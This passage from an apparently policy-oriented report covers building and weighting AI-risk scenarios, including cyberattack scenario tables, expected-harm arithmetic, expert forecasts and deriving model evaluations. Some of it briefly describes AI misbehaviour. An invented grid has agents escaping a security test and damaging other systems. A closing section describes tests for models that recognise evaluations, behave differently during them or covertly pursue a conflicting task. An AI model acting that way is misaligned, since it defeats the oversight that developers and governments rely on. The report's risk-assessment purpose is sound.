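To choose among the combinations, the team favoured attacks that had been common in the past and removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also dropped near-duplicates and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a real difference. According to the methodology paper, AI might give attackers a capability they lack, raise their *throughput* (the number of attacks they can carry out), or make something new possible, such as attacking so many parts of an electricity grid that the existing defences are no longer enough. The team looked for scenarios that would capture each of these effects. None of the rules has a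 numerical cut-off, so the team relied on judgement and revised the list several times with four cybersecurity experts.

| | Attacker's level (1–5) | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Financial or data-rich | Deceiving staff by email, often to obtain a payment |
| 2 | 2 | Financial or data-rich | Buying stolen logins, then stealing data for extortion |
| 3 | 2 | Financial or data-rich | Stealing logins in order to sell access to other criminals |
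| 4 | 3 | Financial or data-rich | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
| 5 | 3 | Small company | Ransomware, with a threat to publish stolen data |
| 6 | 3 | Large company | The same |
| 7 | 4 | Small infrastructure facility | Moving from the office network to the control systems to disrupt them |
| 8 | 4 | Large infrastructure facility | The same |
| 9 | 5 | Government or defence | Long-term espionage with malware that changes its form |

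Scenarios 5 and 6 differ only in the size of the victim, as do 7 and 8. The team included these pairs to find out whether AI helps attackers take on larger and better-defended targets. The other scenarios are harder to compare because each level of attacker appears with only one group of targets. If AI seems to help level 4 attackers more than level 3 attackers, the reason could be the attackers' skill or the difference between a power plant and a bank. No scenario covers transport or emergency services.

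The water attack in this report resembles scenarios 7 and 8, except that its attackers are programmers with no training in hacking. The team might well have removed it under the realism rule. That would be reasonable for attacks without AI, but an evaluator may want to know whether AI lets unskilled people attack infrastructure. The team's interest in novel attacks partly offsets this problem, since it gives them a reason to keep some scenarios without precedent.

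### One scenario for every cell

Mengesha and colleagues looked for scenarios that differed as much as possible, rather than the most likely ones. They chose four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attack and AI-enabled cyberattack. Within these, they preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm, which make it easier to tell when the crisis begins and where a government could intervene. They then assigned each class three of six yes-or-no axes before collecting scenarios.

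| Axis | What it distinguishes | Classes that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether somebody deliberately aims at the outcome | Power, biological, cyber |
| Concentration | Whether few or many people have or use the AI capability | Loss of control, biological, cyber |
| Autonomy | Whether the AI takes the decisive action alone or a human approves it | Power, cyber |
| Legitimacy | Whether the actor has authority to use the capability for this purpose | Power, biological |
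| Type of harm | Whether the harm is tangible or intangible | Loss of control |
| Self-improvement | Whether AI systems have already begun to improve themselves repeatedly | Loss of control |

Three axes with two values each give 8 cells per class, or 32 in total. The team searched published sources for a scenario to put in each cell. The grid below is an invented example of the result for the cyber class.

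| Intended? | Access to the AI | Decisive action | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Few | Human approves | A state uses a secret model to attack a rival's power grid, and officers approve each strike |
| Yes | Few | AI alone | In a war, a state lets its model choose targets, and the attack spreads to neutral countries |
| Yes | Many | Human approves | Criminals direct a public model to shut down a city's water supply for ransom |
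| Yes | Many | AI alone | Gangs release AI agents that find and extort hospitals without further instructions |
| No | Few | Human approves | Engineers at a large cloud company approve a faulty AI-written update, and banks lose service |
| No | Few | AI alone | A developer's agents leave a security test and damage other companies' systems |
| No | Many | Human approves | Thousands of firms accept the same faulty AI-written code, and their payment systems fail together |
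| No | Many | AI alone | Widely sold security agents mistake one another for intruders and disconnect whole networks |

Half of the scenarios in the grid involve no attacker. Planners who began by asking "who might attack us?" would probably have missed all four.

When several scenarios fit the same cell, Mengesha and colleagues choose the most severe, rating severity as national, globally catastrophic or existential. The water attack is a national crisis, so it would be replaced by a scenario in which criminals used a public model to stop container ports around the world for months. This rule ensures that the set includes extreme cases, but a government that prepares for the port attack may not be ready for the water attack. They note elsewhere that they had not yet coded the severity of the cyber scenarios, so they presumably applied the rule to that class by informal judgement.

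The paper gives the size of the finished library as 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another. The results point to 28, because they include the proportions 0.32 and 0.04, which are 9/28 and 1/28 after rounding. No whole number out of 29 rounds to 0.32. If each cell holds at most one scenario, four of the 32 cells are empty. The paper does not explain why. Some combinations may make no sense, or nobody may have published a suitable story.

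### Likely harm and possible harm

SaferAI's procedure suits predict-then-act planning, which needs a set that represents the risk, while the grid suits planning under deep uncertainty, which needs a varied one. An invented example shows what happens when people use one kind of set for the other purpose. Suppose a country has 1,000 damaging AI-enabled incidents a year:

| | Incidents a year | Cost of each | Total cost |
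|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 600 | $1 million | $0.6 billion |
| Ransomware | 350 | $5 million | $1.75 billion |
| Attack on a utility | 49 | $100 million | $4.9 billion |
| Escaped AI agent | 1 | Unknown | Unknown |

Planners have time for four scenarios. To reflect typical incidents, they might choose two frauds and two ransomware attacks, which together represent 95% of all incidents. For a varied set, they would choose one scenario from each row.

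Suppose the government is considering a police unit that traces criminal payments. The unit would look like an excellent general measure in the representative set, where it would help in all four scenarios, but it would help in only two of the four in the varied set. The varied set, however, would mislead an analyst estimating how often utilities are attacked, because utilities appear in a quarter of its scenarios but only about 5% of the incidents.

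The example also shows that choosing scenarios by historical frequency alone would omit most of the harm, because fraud and ransomware make up 95% of the incidents but only about a third of the known cost. SaferAI's team partly avoided this problem by including two attacks on infrastructure and one case of state espionage.

SaferAI's nine scenarios would fill at most four of the cyber grid's eight cells, the "intended" ones, because the team required every combination to include an actor and all nine have an attacker who intends harm. The grid, however, separates accidents from attacks but has no axis for the type of attack. A set could therefore fill all eight cells without including espionage or email fraud, which are among the things a company's security staff most need to know about.

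A developer making a release decision should therefore start with something like SaferAI's procedure, and a government choosing which teams and legal powers to build should start with something like the grid. With little extra work, each could also borrow from the other's method. The developer could check which cells of the grid its scenarios leave empty, and the government could choose the most common scenario in a cell as well as the most severe one.

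### Removing contradictions

Both procedures are simple methods related to *morphological analysis*, which explores every combination of a problem's features. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2006 article by Tom Ritchey on doing this with computers. An analyst lists the features and the values each can take, then compares the values two at a time and crosses out any pair that cannot occur together. Crossing out a pair automatically eliminates every combination that contains it.

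An analyst can describe a crisis at the water company by three features: who set it off (criminals, a state or nobody), the aim (money, disruption or none) and where the AI runs (on a public service, on the attackers' own computers or inside the water company). This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. A crisis that nobody set off cannot have had money or disruption as its aim, and one that criminals or a state set off deliberately must have had some aim. The analyst therefore crosses out four pairings of who set it off and why. Each pairing appears in three combinations, one for each place the AI could run, so 12 combinations disappear and 15 remain.

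Checking pairs saves more work when there are more combinations. Checking SaferAI's 560 combinations individually would take 560 judgements, while checking pairs would take 227 (80 of actor and target, 35 of actor and attack, and 112 of target and attack). Ruling out hobbyist attacks on energy, water, chemicals and critical manufacturing would take four judgements and remove 28 combinations.

That example also shows the risk of marking every ruled-out pair in the same way. A ransom demand will always contradict "nobody wanted money", but a better AI model could enable hobbyists to attack a power plant. An analyst who crosses out both pairs in the same way will forget that the second needs checking again. It would be safer to mark pairs that depend on current facts differently and record the assumption behind each. Comparing values in pairs also misses contradictions that only appear when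 three values are combined.

Applying this method to the 32 cells would have shown which empty cells were contradictory and which merely lacked a published scenario. Planners can leave the contradictory cells empty, but they should write scenarios for the consistent ones themselves.

### Letting software search

Morphological analysis produces combinations of features, but not the sequences of events that could lead to them. Planners need these sequences because they derive tests and response measures from the individual steps. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents software that searches for different endings and a chain of events leading to each.

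An analyst first describes the subject in a form that a computer can process. The description includes the actors and what they want, the starting situation, and a list of possible events with the conditions each requires and the changes it causes. The analyst also names the *drivers*, the features whose final values distinguish one future from another, and sets a budget, which is the maximum number of events in a story. The software returns one story for each combination of driver values that it can reach within the budget. Its rules exclude several kinds of story:

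- stories that break a rule of the subject, such as an embargo by a cartel that has split up
- stories in which an actor does something that serves none of its aims, or in which events have no connection with each other
- stories that leave the planner's main concern unchanged
- stories that end as the planner already expected.

The paper illustrates this with a simplified version of Shell's 1972 scenario planning. The drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East, and the main concern is an importing country's ability to buy oil. If a story can have at most three events, there are 14 possible stories, including one in which nothing happens. The software rejects ten because they include a war or a cartel split that has no consequences. Two more leave the importer's ability to buy oil unchanged. In one of the two remaining stories, war leads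 to an embargo, and in the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows.

Two larger tests started from the situation on 1 January 2021, and their results were compared with what had happened by 1 January 2026. One covered war between six countries, which form 15 pairs. Each pair can be at war or at peace, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible endings. With 65 types of event and a budget of five, the software found eight endings, and five of the pairs were at war in at least one of them. Three of those five pairs did fight in that period: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs did.

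The starting data already listed seven of the 15 pairs as hostile or tense, including all three that later went to war. The software narrowed those seven to five and kept all three. That is useful but much less striking than the comparison with choosing five of the 15 pairs at random, which would have had about a 2% chance of including all three. The authors also wrote the model after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration rather than a test.

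Some of the stories reach the right ending through unlikely events. In the story that ends with war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for help against Russia, whereas in reality Iran supplied Russia with drones. A planner who used that story to decide which relationships to watch would have watched Iran's relationship with Ukraine instead of its relationship with Russia.

The other subject was disruption to four shipping routes. For the Suez Canal, the software found the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo and other companies ran short of parts. For the Panama Canal, it found that ships would divert, but gave the cause as a blockage rather than drought. It also could not find that the shipping company Maersk would move cargo across Panama by rail, because the list of events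 did not include rail.

| | Endings with 4 events | With 5 | With 6 | With 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between six countries | 5 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Suez Canal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Panama Canal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Port of Baltimore | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Strait of Hormuz | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Abdelwahed and colleagues have not applied the software to AI crises. Writing the list of events would be the hard part. For wars they could use an established classification of what states do to each other, but for shipping they had to assemble 17 types of event from several sources and decide for themselves what each required and caused. The list for an AI crisis would have to be made more like the one for shipping. The software would be good at finding combinations of events that a workshop had overlooked, but it could not find events missing from the list. It also treats all its stories as equally plausible,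 so planners would still have to choose among them if it returned hundreds.

### When to stop

Planners have to decide at some point that they have enough scenarios, however they generate them. Mengesha and colleagues say there is no clear limit in principle, and nobody has found an objective rule for when a set is sufficient.

Percentage coverage is an unreliable rule for when to stop adding scenarios, because the total number of combinations depends on how the categories are grouped. SaferAI's nine scenarios are 1.6% of the 560 combinations. If the team had counted after merging the 16 sectors into four groups, there would have been 140 combinations (5 × 4 × 7), and the same nine scenarios would have been 6.4%. Neither percentage measures how much of the risk the scenarios represent, because some combinations are common and damaging while others will never happen.

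A grid is complete only for the axes chosen, so filling every cell is a partly arbitrary place to stop. Adding one axis to each class would double the 32 cells to 64, and using all six axes for every class would give 256. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a different team would have defined a different space.

Planners could also continue until more effort produces nothing new, but this rule can end the search too early. In the shipping results, the number of endings for the Suez Canal stayed at three as the budget rose from four events to seven, so an analyst would have had good reason to think the search was finished. It had still missed the factory stoppages, which did happen. In the war model, by contrast, the budget of seven added three endings with two wars at once. One combined a war between Russia and Ukraine with a war between Iran and the United States, as happened in June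 2025.

Two independent teams can roughly estimate how many scenarios they have both missed by using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose each team writes 20 scenarios and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's scenarios, which suggests that it found about half of all the scenarios there are. The total would then be about 40, of which the teams have found 30. But the teams may not be truly independent. If they have read the same papers, 15 scenarios might appear on both lists, and the estimated total would fall to about 27. The teams would have found 25 scenarios and would think they had almost finished, because they shared the same blind spots. It would help to recruit the second team from another profession or country and not show it the first team's list.

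In practice, the number of scenarios usually depends on the budget. Mengesha and colleagues list 65 government capabilities, and experts would have to assess each one against every scenario. With 28 scenarios that is 1,820 assessments, and each new scenario adds another 65, or 130 if two experts make every assessment. Before a new scenario is fully assessed, two or three experts could spend an hour checking whether it would require a test or response measure that is not already on the list. If ten varied candidates in a row require nothing new, stopping is defensible, provided that the planners chose this rule before they knew the results and kept the ten rejected candidates on file.

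## Weighting the scenarios

Once the scenario set is finished, planners still have to decide how much each scenario counts before they can choose what to fund or test first, because a measure that helps in one scenario may do nothing in another.

In an invented example, a government has five scenarios and can afford one of two measures. Three of the scenarios are biological attacks that differ only in minor details, the fourth is a cyberattack, and the fifth is a loss of control over an AI system. Measure A, a reserve of vaccines and protective equipment, helps in the three biological scenarios. Measure B, a team with the skills and legal powers to disconnect computers quickly, helps in the other two. The same arithmetic would apply to a developer choosing between two tests.

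### Counting, probability and expected harm

The simplest option is to give every scenario equal weight. A helps in three of the five scenarios (60%) and B in two (40%). This method requires no estimates, and anyone can check the result. But the three biological scenarios are nearly the same, so it counts one danger three times.

Planners can instead give each scenario class equal weight, so that the three biological scenarios share a third of the total. A now scores 33% and B 67%. Duplicate scenarios no longer affect the scores, which makes this a reasonable choice for planners who can't say which class is the most dangerous. But they have to decide what counts as a class. If they split cyberattacks into criminal and state attacks, and B helps against both, B's score rises to 75% even though the dangers haven't changed.

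Weighting by probability requires estimating how likely each scenario is. If each biological scenario has a 0.2% chance of happening in a given year, the cyberattack 1% and loss of control 0.1%, the total is 1.7%, of which A covers 35% and B 65%. These weights suit questions about how often something will happen, such as how many staff to keep on call. They ignore severity, so the cyberattack gets more than half of the weight even if it would do much less damage than the others.

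Weighting by *expected harm* takes both into account:

expected harm of scenario *s* = *p*(*s*) × *h*(*s*)

weight of scenario *s* = *p*(*s*) × *h*(*s*) ÷ (total expected harm of all scenarios)

Here *p* is the yearly probability and *h* is the severity. In the example, severity is in billions of dollars.

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Severity | Expected harm a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
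| Each of the three biological attacks | 0.2% | 100 | $200 million | 12.4% |
| Cyberattack | 1% | 1 | $10 million | 0.6% |
| Loss of control | 0.1% | 1,000 | $1,000 million | 62.1% |

B covers about 63% of the expected harm and A about 37%. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international risk management standard ISO 31000 recommends this kind of ranking, with effort proportional to expected harm.

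One advantage of weighting scenarios by probability is that splitting a scenario doesn't change its total weight, provided its probability is split too. Two versions of a biological attack with a 0.1% chance each have the same combined weight as one with a 0.2% chance. If every scenario were weighted equally, the split would double the attack's weight. But experts who estimate the two versions separately may give probabilities that don't add up to the original, so planners should check the total.

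Expected harm also allows comparisons between very different dangers, which a count of scenarios does not. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would happen if AI let an extra 10% of science graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in harm. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts put the expected damage from worms at tens of billions of dollars a year if the relevant AI capability became widely available. Both figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that the two dangers are not wildly different in size.

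### One disputed number

If a more sceptical expert put the yearly chance of loss of control at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, that scenario's expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $100 million, and A's share of the total would rise from 37% to 85%.

| Weighting | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal by scenario | 60% | 40% |
| Equal by class | 33% | 67% |
| Probability | 35% | 65% |
| Expected harm, loss of control at 0.1% | 37% | 63% |
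| Expected harm, loss of control at 0.01% | 85% | 15% |

B covers more expected harm if the probability is above about 0.059%, or 1 in 1,700, and A covers more if it is below that. Both experts regard loss of control as very unlikely, so in ordinary conversation they might seem to agree.

The severity estimate can matter just as much. If loss of control would cost $100 trillion, B covers 94% of the expected harm even at the sceptic's probability. There is no agreed figure for human extinction, so an analyst who chooses a large enough one can make that scenario outweigh all the others at almost any probability. An analyst can also underestimate total risk. Murray and colleagues warn that their own method probably does so when rare, extreme events cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

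### Worst cases and regret

Two well-known rules avoid probabilities altogether. Under the worst-case rule, or *minimax*, planners choose the measure whose worst outcome is the least bad. Under *minimax regret*, they first compare each measure with the best one available in the same scenario:

regret(*d*, *s*) = harm(*d*, *s*) − the lowest harm that any available measure would leave in *s*

They then choose the measure *d* whose largest regret across all the scenarios is smallest. Here harm(*d*, *s*) is the harm that remains in scenario *s* after they choose *d*. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) points out that this is the worst-case rule applied to regrets instead of harms. A Bayesian approach would also need a probability for each scenario.

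Suppose each measure prevents all the harm in the scenarios where it helps. If the government chooses A and loses control of an AI system, it suffers $1 trillion of damage that B would have prevented. If it chooses B, its largest regret is $100 billion, from a biological attack. Both rules therefore favor B, and would do so even if the chance of losing control were one in a billion.

But if someone removes loss of control from the set, A's largest regret falls to the one from the $1 billion cyberattack, and both rules choose A. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, argue that planners who use such rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a very few scenarios. In the example, planners would argue over whether loss of control belongs in the set instead of whether its probability is 0.1% or 0.01%.

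Another weakness of regret appears when planners consider more measures. Suppose B would prevent only 5% of the harm from loss of control, and an official proposes measure C, a ban on connecting AI systems to public services. C would limit the damage from loss of control but slow the response to an outbreak so much that the outbreak's damage would triple. The table shows the harm remaining under each measure, in billions of dollars.

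| Measure | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 200 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 950 | 100 | 150 |
| C | 300 | 1 | 800 | – | 300 |

Minimax regret selects A when A and B are the only options, but adding C makes it select B, even though C itself ranks last. Anderson and Zachary warn that people can exploit this. An official who wanted B could propose C purely to make A look worse. The plain worst-case rule does no better here, since it selects C, under which an outbreak would do three times the damage.

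These rules make more sense for harms that society will not accept at any plausible probability. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for everything else. A government could similarly fund a minimum response to loss of control first, then allocate the rest of the budget according to expected harm.

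### How experts estimate the probabilities

With so few past events to count, planners have to ask experts. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* describes the usual advice, which is to ask a diverse group and combine the answers, either by discussion or by calculation. The *IDEA protocol* does some of both. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, explain how to run it. As Murray and colleagues apply it to AI, it has four steps:

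1. Each expert makes an individual estimate.
2. The experts discuss their first estimates together.
3. Each expert can then revise the estimate.
4. The organisers combine the revised estimates.

For each quantity, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. An expert might say that the yearly chance of loss of control is probably 0.05%, and be 80% confident that it lies between 0.005% and 0.3%. The best guess alone would favour A, but the range extends well to both sides of 0.059%, so this expert doesn't have a firm view on which measure covers more harm.

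The discussion need not end in agreement. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, a recent exercise with 33 participants, kept scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus, so that group pressure would not distort individual judgements. Organisers may therefore have to combine estimates that are still far apart, and their method can decide the result.

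Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of loss of control at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The mean is 0.22%, which favours B, while the median is 0.01%, which favours A. The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert, but the median would be the same if that expert had said 0.02%. A planner who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the mean, and one who suspects that extreme answers are mistakes has a reason to prefer the median. Planners should choose between the two before they see the estimates.

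Murray and colleagues keep the disagreement visible for longer. Their software picks one expert at random, uses all of that expert's numbers to calculate a total risk, and repeats this many times. This preserves connections between one person's answers, for example if an expert who expects many attackers also expects them to be skilled. But giving each expert the same chance of selection still weights them equally, so a panel with three people from the same institute counts that institute's view three times.

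The protocol is also slow. Murray and colleagues found that one risk model could take scarce experts up to a month of part-time work. To check part of the process, they sent a cybersecurity expert 12 baseline probabilities to review, having secretly falsified three, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one reviewer in a field with good records. They also tried using a language model in place of experts, and its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. Jackson and colleagues see a risk of circularity in this, because the systems producing the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed.

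### How far experts disagree

Many of the best figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys both subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. In its 2022 tournament, which Hadshar and the institute describe in a joint post, 169 people estimated the chances of various catastrophes. In a later project, the institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI discuss their reasons. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The newest survey, from May and June 2026, is in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

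| Source | Event | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar | AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% (superforecasters) | 0.35% (experts) | 35 |
| Hadshar | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% (superforecasters) | 12% (experts) | 6 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% (sceptical group) | 20% (concerned group) | 167 |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak in 2028 | 0.005% (lower quartile) | 1% (upper quartile) | 200 |
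| Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% (experts, if AI progress is slow) | 1% (experts, if it is rapid) | 12.5 |

In the outbreak survey, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least a 200-fold difference. The reported median of 0.3% doesn't show this spread. The tenfold dispute in the invented example is modest by comparison.

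The last row suggests that some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. The median expert's two estimates come to roughly 0.02% and 0.2% a year when spread over the four and a half years to the end of 2030. These fall on either side of the 0.059% at which the ranking in the example changes. The events differ, since losing a tenth of humanity is much worse than losing $1 trillion, but the comparison shows that one person could reasonably favour A if progress is slow and B if it is fast. Planners could therefore set separate weights for each pace of progress.

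Forecasters' estimates were much closer for less extreme harm. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave it 70%, and members of the public gave it 35%. Probabilities this large can't differ by a factor of 100, but the two forecasting groups do agree that such an event is more likely than not. Probability weights are likely more useful for scenarios of this size than for the most extreme catastrophes in the set.

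Survey wording also affects the estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, anchoring on an initial number and the selection of participants among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Saeri and colleagues, who used a much lower bar for catastrophe, caution that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that catastrophes from the different risks are probably correlated. Adding those figures together, or comparing one of them directly with a figure in the table, would produce meaningless weights.

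It would help to know whose estimates to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. But Parry and colleagues found a difference on a narrower subject when they asked forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models and some with only the internet. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least. Yet the 15 most accurate forecasters disagreed widely about the probability of an outbreak, with quartiles of 0.01% and 0.725%.

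New evidence can help set the weights, though it is sometimes mixed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Applying the same fivefold rise to the three biological probabilities in the example would raise A's share of expected harm from 37% to 75%, even with loss of control at 0.1%.

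In the laboratory trial, by contrast, only 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Forecasters had expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete them. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters again, their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak had fallen slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers had narrowed considerably. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for current ones.

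### The case for refusing weights

One response to disagreement on this scale is to leave the weights out, as Mengesha and colleagues deliberately do when they apply their decision rules. They accept that planners could add predictions as weights, but think this would bring back the problems of planning around what seems likely.

This position has strengths. If a ranking depends on one number that nobody can check, whoever supplies that number controls the ranking. Estimates may also look more precise than they are, and officials can use a low one to dismiss an unfamiliar danger. A count of scenarios is at least easy to understand, and it shows how many kinds of crisis a measure would help with, which is useful to know.

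But the mix of scenarios then determines the weights. If the aim is to reduce harm, counting the five scenarios equally amounts to treating their expected harms as equal. With the cyberattack at 1% a year, they are equal only if each biological attack has a 0.01% chance and loss of control a 0.001% chance. That loss-of-control figure is a tenth of even the sceptic's estimate in the example, so a planner who weighted the scenarios equally to avoid choosing between 0.1% and 0.01% would in effect be using a lower number than either.

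Mengesha and colleagues use a grid that makes three near-copies of one attack much less likely to dominate, but the grid's axes also affect the weights. When every cell is full, accidents get half the weight in the cyber class, regardless of how common they are.

Counting scenarios instead of weighting them doesn't prevent manipulation either. Someone who favours A can raise its share from 60% to 75% by writing three more biological scenarios, just as someone who favours B can exaggerate the probability of loss of control when scenarios are weighted. The exaggerated probability is probably easier to catch, because it is written down and other experts can challenge it, whereas adding scenarios looks like diligence. Refusing to assign weights is therefore safer only if planners have decided beforehand, and for good reasons, which scenarios to include.

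### Finding the weights that matter

Planners can use scenario weights without trusting every estimate. They can work out how much each weight would have to change to alter the decision, then debate only the weights that could plausibly change that much.

In the example, A covers more expected harm if we use the sceptic's 0.01% for loss of control. The yearly chance of the cyberattack would have to rise from 1% to 50% for B to cover more, so debating whether it is 1% or 3% would be a waste of time. The combined chance of the biological attacks would have to fall from 0.6% to 0.11%. The forecasters in the outbreak survey disagreed by more than that, so this estimate deserves attention. The chance of loss of control does too, but experts only need to say whether it is above or below 1 in 1,700 a year. That is easier than giving an exact figure, and if they all give the same answer, their remaining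 disagreement doesn't affect the choice.

Jackson and colleagues similarly note that two whole risk models can give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the possible measures in the same order, which may be what matters for choosing between them. They also warn that some models' conclusions change across the plausible range of inputs. Planners who find this should report that the ranking is unsettled instead of using the middle estimate, which would hide the problem. The ranking alone is also not enough to tell whether a risk exceeds a fixed limit.

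If experts still disagree about an important number, planners can calculate regret across the experts' estimates instead of across the scenarios. The table is based on the assumptions that each measure prevents all the harm in the scenarios where it helps, and that spending half as much on a measure achieves half the effect.

| Spending | Expected harm avoided a year if loss of control is at 0.1% | If it is at 0.01% | Largest regret |
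|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | $600 million | $600 million | $410 million |
| All on B | $1,010 million | $110 million | $490 million |
| Half on each | $805 million | $355 million | $245 million |

Dividing the money is never the best of the three options, but it limits the harm from believing the wrong expert. Some measures don't divide well. For example, a team with half the legal powers it needs may be unable to act at all.

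The other option is to pay for better evidence. Murray and colleagues recommend directing research at the uncertainties that most affect the estimated risk, including the most influential disagreements between experts. If planners think the two estimates are equally likely, spending everything on A avoids an average of $600 million a year, slightly more than B or an even split. If they could find out which estimate was right before choosing, they would avoid an average of $805 million. A study that settled the question would be worth up to $205 million a year, but a study of the cyberattack's exact probability would be worth almost nothing to this decision.

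## Deriving evaluation targets for AI models

Once planners know which scenarios matter most, evaluators can turn each one into a test. They break the scenario into steps and find those that hold back an attacker or would normally stop an accident. They then work out what a model would have to do to get past those steps, choose a task as a proxy for that ability, and decide which result would make them act. The last decision is the hardest to justify, and developers and researchers make it in quite different ways.

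### Finding the steps that matter

In the water attack, the three steps (entry, the undetected move and disabling the pump computers) have success rates of 10%, 5% and 20% without AI. Perfect help with entry would multiply the criminals' overall chance of success by 10, with the undetected move by 20, and with disabling the computers by 5. AI could therefore make the most difference to the undetected move. Murray and colleagues did not ask experts about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, because even perfect help with such a step would raise the overall chance by less than a fifth.

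Measuring the resources each step takes can give a different answer. Rodriguez and colleagues, who studied the 12,000 cyber incidents, define a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10% of the resources an attack requires. Suppose entry takes 900 hours of work and the other two steps take 50 hours each. Entry is then the only bottleneck, although it succeeds twice as often as the undetected move. A model that cut the 900 hours to 100 would not make any single attack more likely to succeed, but the group could attempt five times as many. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because these apply to more kinds of risk, but consider the two approaches complementary.

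Sometimes AI can do little about the step that limits attackers most. For example, Meta has not set a threshold for nuclear weapons, partly because the main obstacle is getting the materials, not expert knowledge. A test of a model's knowledge of nuclear physics would therefore measure help with something that holds back few attackers.

If nobody intends the harm, evaluators can look for whatever would normally prevent it. Meta concluded that many routes to loss of control involve the failure of the same few control mechanisms. It therefore tests for abilities that would defeat those mechanisms, rather than trying to list every catastrophe that could follow. These abilities include recognising a test and behaving differently during it, and carrying out a second, conflicting task without doing the assigned one noticeably worse.

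### Stating the capability

"Helps with cyberattacks" is too vague to test. A testable statement specifies who is using the model, what defences they face and what they could have done without the model.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it can take to turn phrases common in developers' frameworks, such as "non-expert" and "expert-level", into criteria. Most of the team worked at Amazon. For biology, a non-expert had to have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a major or minor in the field. Each scenario had to aim at 100 or more casualties, and the comparison was with public tools such as a search engine.

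Participants then wrote attack plans in one of three groups. One group had only internet search, another had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The design separates the model's help with writing a plan from its help with improving one, which a comparison of two groups could not do.

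The result depended on the criterion. Some plans written with the model were rated equal to expert instruction across the weapon types, but the team confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. A threshold of "expert-level instructions" would therefore have triggered warnings in several areas, and a threshold of "material uplift" in only one. The results do not apply to complete beginners or skilled scientists, because the team deliberately excluded both.

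### Choosing a stand-in task

Evaluators can't attack a real water company, so they use a *proxy task*, such as crossing a mock network. How hard the task should be depends on what they want to show.

Some developers make a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. If the argument is that the model lacks a dangerous ability, the proxy task should be easier than the real step. A model that cannot cross a mock network with weak monitoring is unlikely to cross a real one with good monitoring. But a model that succeeds may still be harmless, so the developer needs a harder and more realistic task before concluding that it is dangerous.

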